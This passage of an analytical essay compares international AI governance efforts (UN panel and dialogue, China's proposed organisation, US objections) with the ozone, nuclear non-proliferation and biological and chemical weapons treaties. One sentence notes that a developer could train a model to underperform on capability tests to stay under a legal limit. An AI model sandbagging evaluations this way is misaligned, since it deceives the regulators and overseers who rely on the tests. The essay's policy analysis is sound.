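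EU bodies also issued eight of the 13 documents, and a single EU expert group wrote four of them. The list of 157 concepts therefore reflects European thinking more than the world's. The count of 18 shared concepts is less prone to this bias, because only two of the six hand-coded documents came from the EU. However, the paper is inconsistent about which document was the sixth. Its description of the method lists a UN report, but its results table lists the Council of Europe's treaty instead.

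### The UN's panel and its dialogue

The UN has since set up both bodies that the Global Digital Compact promised. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members and is co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's first report, in which the panel states that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel also warns that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late to act.

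The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. This probably makes it easier for rival governments to accept the panel's findings. It also means that the UN has no body to decide which of the AI dangers the panel describes are unacceptable.

That discussion takes place at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN invited all 193 member states, and 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The General Assembly asked the Dialogue to discuss cooperation and share good practice to help AI serve the Sustainable Development Goals and close digital divides, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, but did not ask it to negotiate rules.

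The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, saw opinion converging. Participants agreed on points that few, if any, governments would dispute: that AI has great promise and wide-ranging effects, that gaps in computing power and skills determine which countries can benefit, that human rights and children need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone.

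The consultations before the meeting drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with few data centres and AI engineers may reasonably worry more about missing out on AI than about AI going wrong. The panel's figures help explain this. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, which leaves roughly 10% for everyone else.

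The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The General Assembly has not yet authorised any later sessions.

### China's organisation and America's objections

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it there. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the organisation aims to follow a "people-centered approach" and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair".

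The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and 12 Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Seven more countries signed on 31 July, including Iran, Vietnam, Tanzania and Georgia (Fudan University, 2026). Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy. Its government evidently saw no conflict between the two agreements, and signing both is easier because neither has yet required it to do anything difficult.

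The phrase "people-centered" may well fit the pattern that Golpayegani and colleagues describe, although they did not study Chinese documents. A European official may take it to suggest a person's rights against the state. Chinese officials more often use such language about the living standards, development and social stability they expect the state to provide. An agreement could include the phrase without settling whether a government may use AI to monitor its critics.

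China also says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. They criticise countries that use export controls to gain a strategic advantage, and blame this "zero-sum game mindset" for weakening cooperation. China has an interest in that argument, since American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips. But it has held a similar position for several years. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* that China also supported inclusive, consensus-based governance at Bletchley, in the General Assembly and at the 2025 Paris summit.

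American policy has changed much more. Under President Biden, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's treaty and led the General Assembly's first AI resolution. In September 2025, the Trump administration told the Security Council that it "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Five months later, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that AI governance must be local because countries have different needs, and that bureaucracy and centralised control would hold back adoption. The administration also worries that rivals such as China and Russia would shape any global standards.

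The United States objects mainly to global bodies with authority, and it still makes international agreements about AI. It leads Pax Silica, a coalition for securing supplies of chips and minerals that had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. At the coalition's summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI-driven growth. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that a State Department official opposed global standards but was willing to coordinate on harms. So the United States might support an agreement on a short list of specific harms, but not a shared vision of the future or a UN agency to pursue it.

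### How the ozone treaties turned a broad aim into limits

Vague agreements sometimes grow into strict ones. A framework convention is a treaty that sets a broad aim and a process for later adding more specific agreements, called protocols. The best-known success of this method is the protection of the ozone layer.

By the early 1980s many scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying ozone. Governments could not agree to restrict CFCs, but in 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (unrelated to the Vienna Convention on treaty law). Its parties promised to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, do research and exchange information, without having to cut CFCs.

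The limits came two years later in the Montreal Protocol. It required industrial countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then to halve it by the end of the 1990s. Negotiators defined consumption so that governments could calculate it from production and customs records:

consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol weighted each chemical by how much ozone a kilogram of it destroys, so a government could work out whether it was complying and others could check its figures. Governments signed it before scientists had confirmed that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

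Trade measures gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the protocol, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those that stayed out had fewer customers and suppliers. China and India still had leverage, because their growing demand for refrigerators could have undone the cuts elsewhere. They joined only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch. Every UN member has since joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals the protocol controls.

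The parties also agreed in advance that a two-thirds majority can tighten the limit on a chemical the protocol already covers, and that the new limit binds even the countries that voted against it. Scientists can check what governments report by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they found that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising although countries reported almost no production. Measurements indicated that eastern China was a main source. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

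### The proposed framework convention for AI

Cass-Beggs and colleagues, writing for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, propose the same method for advanced AI. Their proposal starts with a convention whose objective is "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI on behalf of all humanity. The convention would aim to share the benefits of AI, reduce global risks, and make legitimate decisions about the future. These three aims correspond closely to definitions by goals, harms and procedure. States could then negotiate protocols on up to nine topics, from access to AI to the concentration of power, without letting the hardest one delay the rest.

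The first protocol would address catastrophic risks, because Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect states to agree on those more easily. It would place AI systems in four tiers. Systems with negligible global risk would need no common rules. Developers and users of systems with manageable risk would need a licence that met global standards. Only an international laboratory could develop systems in the third tier, and nobody could develop systems with unacceptable risk until better safety methods existed. A scientific commission would assess the risks, and a political council would set the thresholds and impose sanctions. An agency would monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes.

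They cite the UN conventions on climate change and organised crime as models, not the ozone treaty. The climate convention is a less encouraging precedent. States adopted it in 1992, and in the 1997 Kyoto Protocol they set limits in tonnes on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, much as they had for CFCs. But the United States never ratified Kyoto, Canada withdrew, and global emissions kept rising. A measurable limit was not enough. CFCs had a few large producers and substitutes were within reach, whereas fossil fuels powered the whole economy.

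AI has something in common with both. A few companies make the most advanced chips and train the most capable models, which should make monitoring easier. But governments expect AI to affect the whole economy as well as the military balance. Specialised AI systems could replace AGI for some purposes, such as designing medicines, but probably not for a government that wants a decisive strategic advantage.

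### Whether AGI offers a measurable limit

The four tiers depend on measuring risk, which is much harder than weighing CFCs. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear power, where regulators typically require the chance of severe reactor core damage to be below one in 10,000 per year. Engineers can estimate that chance from the failure rates of pumps and valves and decades of operating experience. Nobody has comparable experience with AGI, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that methods for assessing AI risk are at a very early stage.

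One proposal is that regulators should use the most cautious estimates within a reasonable range. This is sensible when the range is narrow. But if one group of experts put the chance of catastrophe from a new system at 10% and another put it at one in 10,000, the rule would prohibit the system, and governments that wanted it would argue that the first group was unreasonable and shouldn't count as experts.

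States could limit what an AI system can do instead of how risky it is, but test results depend on how the tester runs the model. GPT-6 Astra scored so much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a software adapter that the same model could be well below a legal limit in one test and well above it in another. A developer could also train its model to do badly on the test to stay under the limit.

Computing power is the closest equivalent to kilograms of CFCs. Developers can count the operations used to train a model, and large data centres are hard to hide. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But developers learn to do more with the same amount of computing, whereas the damage a kilogram of CFC-11 does to the ozone layer stays the same. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability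 every year. After five years, a developer could stay within the limit and still build a system that would originally have needed 32 times as much computing as the limit allows. A limit on training also doesn't restrict how many copies of a finished model people run.

States could deal with the first problem by lowering the limit regularly, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol can do by majority vote. The commission proposed by Cass-Beggs and colleagues would update its risk assessments as the technology changes. The body that could change the limit would then matter more than the number in the treaty. The United States would have to let other countries help set limits for American companies, and the Trump administration rejects that kind of authority.

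Trade measures could work for AI too, since a country that can't buy advanced chips will struggle to train frontier models. In their most dangerous scenario, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would deny computing power to anyone outside the regulated system. If the United States and China both joined, this would be a serious threat to almost every other country. If the United States stayed out, the members would be trying to exclude the country that has most of the computing power. The members would still have some leverage, because American chip companies depend on factories in Taiwan and on Dutch chipmaking machines. But the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and Taiwan endorsed its principles, so neither seems likely to use that leverage against the United States.

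All of these limits concern harm. Money may be the easiest of AI's benefits to measure. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away all profits above a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, far above what any company has ever earned, so the promise costs nothing today. They think companies are more likely to accept such a commitment, and to honour it, if they make it before the profits arrive. The claim about honouring it is doubtful, because a company that had earned a trillion dollars would have a strong reason to escape the promise and plenty of money to spend on doing so.

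## Nuclear weapons: from the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments could phase out CFCs because no country depended on them for its defence. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison for AGI, since a government that gives them up may be vulnerable to one that has kept them. Governments have tried twice to bring nuclear weapons under worldwide control. The first attempt began in 1946 with the Baruch Plan, when only the United States had them. The second produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, when five countries had them.

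### The Baruch Plan

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of the American government's wartime research, were thinking about international control before the first bomb was ready. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they estimated in September 1944 that the United States and Britain had a head start of three or four years at most, and argued that after that only international agreements could provide security. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

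In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission. On 14 June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed to the Commission an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security (his speech is reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and have the sole right to study atomic explosives. Countries could run research reactors and other harmless projects under licence.

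International ownership would have simplified inspection. If countries run their own plants, inspectors have to work out whether each one is making reactor fuel or bombs. Under Baruch's plan, any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would have been a violation. Baruch also expected the line between dangerous and harmless activities to move as technology changed, so he wanted a way to revise it.

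Most of these ideas came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had largely shaped that spring. Baruch added penalties, which he wanted countries to fix in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material without permission or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He warned that a country that seized a plant might build a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate. He therefore wanted to suspend the great powers' veto in the Security Council for these cases, saying that "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

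Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the control system was working and countries had agreed on the penalties. It would also release its technical knowledge in stages. The Soviet Union would have to let foreigners survey its uranium deposits while the United States was still armed.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. Countries would sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all of them within three months, according to nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had atomic weapons to destroy, and it would have had no reliable way to check whether the Soviet Union was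 building a bomb.

Both sides faced a commitment problem. The Soviet government had no guarantee that the Americans would disarm once they knew where its uranium and laboratories were, especially as Baruch made the offer subject to American "constitutional processes", which allowed the Senate to reject it. The Americans could not be sure that the Soviet Union would accept inspectors once the American bombs were gone.

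Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico backed the American plan on the day Gromyko spoke, according to the telegram *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*. At the end of December the commission approved the plan by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still needed the Security Council's approval, and the Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, never adopted it. The lopsided vote probably confirmed the Soviet Union's fear that it would be outvoted in an Authority where it had no veto.

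### Why the plan failed

Researchers disagree about whether a better offer could have succeeded. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarises two explanations of the plan's failure. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe give a longer list of causes, including the start of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

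A third explanation is that Stalin wanted his own bomb whatever the terms. Soviet documents show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. The US Energy Department's history of the talks on OSTI reports that the American embassy in Moscow saw no sign that the Soviets would abandon their "own gigantic atomic research project". If Stalin had already decided, a fairer plan would have failed too. But according to the same history, neither side showed any inclination to change its position in the six months after Baruch's speech, so we don't know how Stalin would have responded to a better offer.

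The American monopoly also gave less leverage than it seems, because the Soviet Union could expect to build its own bomb within a few years without a deal. Soviet spies had already sent home designs from the American bomb project. The Soviet Union also had the largest army in Europe, and the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946. President Truman could have tried to get more from the monopoly by threatening to attack Soviet laboratories, but he did not.

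### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

By 1964 Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons too. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear powers. The United States and the Soviet Union could by then devastate each other, and neither wanted more countries to gain that ability. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this mutual vulnerability made possible the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

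Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to make or acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate disarmament. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed only nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons. It defines these as states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. India tested its first device in 1974, so it could join only by disarming.

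The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not define "nuclear weapon", but it requires countries that renounce such weapons to accept checks on all their peaceful nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear energy and prevent its military use, uses thresholds called significant quantities. These are roughly the amounts from which a country could make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, 3–5% of most reactor fuel and about 90% of weapons-grade uranium.

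The promise of peaceful technology is vaguer. Countries have an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but the treaty sets no limit on enrichment. A country that has enriched uranium to 60% has already done nearly all the work of reaching 90%, and it can say that it wants the uranium for research. Whether such enrichment counts as peaceful therefore depends on the country's purpose, which inspectors cannot measure.

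Disarmament is the least precise part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The parties must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline or warhead limit and has no inspections to verify disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the parties also have a duty to conclude the negotiations, but its opinion doesn't provide a way to measure good faith. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, partly because of separate American–Russian treaties that set numerical limits and allowed inspections. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026.

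Countries without nuclear weapons once had leverage over this promise, because the treaty originally ran for 25 years and the parties had to decide in 1995 whether to extend it. They extended it indefinitely, in return for commitments that were not legally binding, including one to work towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. That goal has still not been met. A shorter extension would have let the countries without nuclear weapons bargain again when it expired.

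Nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, though it is hard to say how much. Germany, Japan and South Korea also had American protection, which reduced their need for bombs of their own.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

Enforcement begins with a declaration. Each country without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and reports how much nuclear material it has and where. The operator of each plant keeps accounts, much as a shop keeps track of its stock:

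material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms, receives 50 and ships 60, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 88, the missing 2 kilograms may be a measurement error or a theft. Theft is harder to detect this way at bigger plants. A 1% error at a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year comes to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs.

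Inspectors therefore supplement the accounts by measuring samples, sealing containers and using cameras to check whether anyone has moved material between visits. The IAEA aims to detect a missing significant quantity within a month if the material is plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a country could use in a bomb without much processing.

If inspectors can't resolve a problem, the director general takes it to the IAEA's board of 35 countries. The board can vote that a country is in "non-compliance" with its safeguards agreement and report it to the Security Council. It can also cut off technical help, but only the Council can order all UN members to impose sanctions. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto on the Council, and the NPT leaves that veto in place.

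### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq showed that a country could cheat without falsifying its accounts of declared material. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre. After Iraq lost, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not visited. The IAEA's board found Iraq in non-compliance in July 1991, and inspectors spent the following years dismantling the programme.

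The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a country provides more information and lets inspectors look for undeclared activities. Iraq had to accept even wider inspections because it had lost a war, so its case is little guide to how to inspect a country that can refuse. Inspections also did not protect Iraq from invasion later. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme, but the United States and its allies invaded that month, citing weapons of mass destruction.

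In North Korea, the inspectors caught the problem early. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but didn't let them in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the inspectors' samples indicated several. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board found it in non-compliance in April 1993.

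North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal again and said it needed to give only one more day's notice. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions on North Korea's trade in arms and nuclear technology only after it tested a bomb in October 2006.

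North Korea used its membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to obtain nuclear know-how, then left when the rules became inconvenient. The treaty lets a country withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Sanctions hurt North Korea's economy, but it has kept its weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

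### Iran and the limits of inspection

Iran's case went through every step of the procedure. The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council ordered it to stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions when it didn't. The sanctions were one reason for a 2015 deal, under which Iran accepted strict limits on enrichment and the Council suspended the sanctions. The deal also prevented a veto from blocking the return of sanctions. If a party complained of a serious violation, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

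The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then exceeded the deal's limits and began enriching uranium to 60%. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in.

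Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. At 60% enrichment, that amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants, but Iran has not said what happened to the uranium. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. In its June 2026 resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA board stated that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. This is not a finding that Iran is building a bomb, which inspectors could hardly establish without access.

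Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 Iran deal's mechanism to bring back UN sanctions in September 2025, but Russia and China disputed the move's validity. In September 2026, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to extend the panel of experts monitoring the sanctions, though 11 of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). The mechanism had kept Russia and China from vetoing the sanctions' return, but it could not make them help carry the sanctions out. China blamed the impasse on the American withdrawal from the deal and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026).

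Eight days before that veto, and nearly 15 months after the finding of non-compliance, the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council again. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) described action by the Council as unlikely. According to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, the Council discussed the case in October and Russia disputed the legality of the meeting.

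Iran's president says the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic deal. In November its government told the IAEA that it could not discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026). Iranian members of parliament have also drafted several bills to leave the NPT and are waiting for the country's leaders to decide, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026).

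Bombing stopped enrichment at the known plants, which the Security Council had been unable to do. But it also caused inspectors to lose track of the most dangerous material. A government that expects more bombing has a further reason to keep inspectors out, because a report on where its uranium is could help an attacker choose targets.

### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's parties meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. They adopt a final document only by consensus, so any party can block it. The conference that ended on 22 May 2026 was the third in a row to end without one. L'Orient Today reported that its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, wrote four drafts but decided not to submit the text for adoption.

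The immediate obstacle to agreeing on a document at the 2026 review conference was a dispute over Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, American diplomats insisted on keeping a passage that criticised Iran, while Iran rejected that passage and objected to the removal of another condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. Russia had blocked the 2022 document over references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied, and the United States had blocked the 2015 document over plans for a conference on the Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction that was promised in 1995.

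Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious disarmament talks. The conference failed even though the final draft, according to IPS, had weakened much of the language on their obligations. The treaty remains in force, including the duty to accept inspectors, but the parties can no longer agree on how well they are keeping their promises.

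### What AI researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early years of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many take the IAEA as a model for an AI agency, but most of these also stress its limits, including its record on enforcement.

Hatz argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons is useful even though the technologies differ. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and take radical proposals seriously because governments once did. Zaidi and Dafoe, for example, find that between 1944 and 1951 the shock of the bomb led governments to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

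This defence is partly right, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, since a nuclear policy that would fail for AI also counts as a useful lesson. The selection of works also favours the analogy. Hatz left out articles that discussed it without engaging enough with a nuclear case or making recommendations for AI, which probably excluded some of its harsher critics.

The most serious difference is that people can copy software. If someone steals 25 kilograms of uranium-235 from a plant, the plant's accounts may reveal the loss, but copying a trained AI model leaves nothing missing. Nuclear secrets were copied too. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, but Pakistan still needed years to build the centrifuges and enrich enough uranium. Someone who steals a copy of a model needs only enough computers to run it.

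Supporters of the analogy reply that states can control the advanced chips that developers need in large numbers to train a frontier model. Mauricio Baker concludes that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is in nuclear arms control, provided that governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in time. This argument is strong for new training runs, which is why later proposals rely so heavily on checking chips, but weaker for models that already exist. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing, acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel.

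Private companies' leading role in AI weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons less than critics suggest. Governments ran the first bomb projects, but nuclear safeguards already cover privately owned plants because each state is responsible for what happens on its territory. An AI treaty could make states responsible for AI companies in the same way. The harder problem may be political, since companies that expect enormous profits from AGI have the motive and the money to lobby against such a treaty.

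AI also has far more uses than nuclear technology. The NPT's negotiators managed to write rules for a technology with both civilian and military uses, but inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium. No comparable measurement separates an AI research assistant from an AI weapon designer, and the same model may be both. A government that accepted strict limits on AI would also give up much more economic growth than one that went without enrichment.

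Nuclear strategy has also inspired proposals that don't depend on inspectors. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival powers threaten to sabotage the infrastructure needed for superintelligence, to deter one another from trying to dominate through it. The strikes on Iran suggest a weakness in this idea. An attacker can destroy a data centre, but copies of the model may survive elsewhere, and the victim will be less willing to let anyone look for them.

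Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad AI agreement until they share an understanding of what makes their rivalry stable and what they would gain from restraint. The NPT rested on such an understanding because the Soviet Union caught up while the United States still had few bombs. If the first country to build AGI gained a decisive strategic advantage, its rivals might never catch up, and the mutual vulnerability that made the NPT possible would not arise.

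## Biological and chemical weapons: one kind of definition, with and without inspection

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons make a government's purpose the test of what is legal, even though nuclear inspectors can't measure purpose. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, these treaties ban the weapons for every member. They define the banned weapons in nearly the same way, but only the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors, so comparing the two gives some idea of what inspection adds.

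### The general purpose criterion

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 both use the general purpose criterion, which treats a dangerous substance as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose for it. The biological convention (*BTWC Text*, 1972) forbids countries to make or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The chemical convention bans toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them), with a similar exception for permitted purposes.

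The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the chemical convention. Its members may use toxic chemicals for peaceful work such as industry and medicine, for protection against chemical weapons, for military purposes that don't depend on the chemicals being toxic, and for law enforcement. The convention therefore allows police to use tear gas on rioters but bans its use as a method of warfare.

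Thiodiglycol is an ingredient in pen ink, according to PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents*, and also a precursor of sulfur mustard, the blistering agent that armies used in the First World War. An ink company may buy it legally, but if a defence ministry buys an identical drum to make mustard, that drum is already a chemical weapon under the convention. The convention also requires the amount to fit the stated purpose, so a company that needs five tonnes a year for its ink but stores 500 would have to explain the excess.

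The criterion also covers substances nobody has invented yet. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the ban applies to any chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it appears on the convention's lists. If the ban had covered only named poisons, a government could have evaded it by developing a new one. For the same reason, *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the non-profit NTI, concludes that the biological convention already applies to pathogens designed with AI.

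### The biological convention and the Soviet programme

The biological convention took effect in 1975 and has 189 parties, according to the UN disarmament office's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969 without waiting for other countries, so the United States had already given up something it could have offered in exchange for inspections. The Soviet Union had long opposed foreign inspectors on its territory. The negotiators settled for a treaty under which countries promise to consult one another about problems and can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

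The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme soon after signing the convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. It included Biopreparat, an agency that officially made vaccines and medicines. Some of the programme's scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, which they had no way to check under the convention.

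In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign governments that suspected otherwise had no right to inspect the plant. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) points out that the Biological Weapons Convention failed to detect the Soviet weapons programme and that defectors exposed it. One of them, the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, fled to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

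The right to complain has been of little use. Russia was the first country to invoke it formally, in 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting weapons laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation, and the United States, Britain and France voted against.

From 1995 the parties negotiated a protocol to add inspections. It would have required countries to declare sites such as high-security laboratories, accept visits to some of them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put commercial secrets and defence research at risk. It is hard to answer both objections at once, because inspections thorough enough to catch a cheat would also reveal more of an honest country's secrets.

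American defence research showed how unclear a permitted purpose can be. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to learn how well it worked. The US government considered this defensive, but some arms control experts thought it broke the convention. A foreign inspector who found the device would have had to decide whether to believe that its purpose was defensive.

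### The talks of 2025 and 2026

The parties returned to verification in 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the convention. In the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), its chair proposed a second working group to develop ways of checking compliance. That group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site checks, investigations of alleged violations and possibly a permanent organisation. It would report to the review conference due in 2032, so even if the parties accept the proposal, inspectors may be many years away. The draft would also raise the convention's support staff from four people to seven, compared with about 500 at the OPCW.

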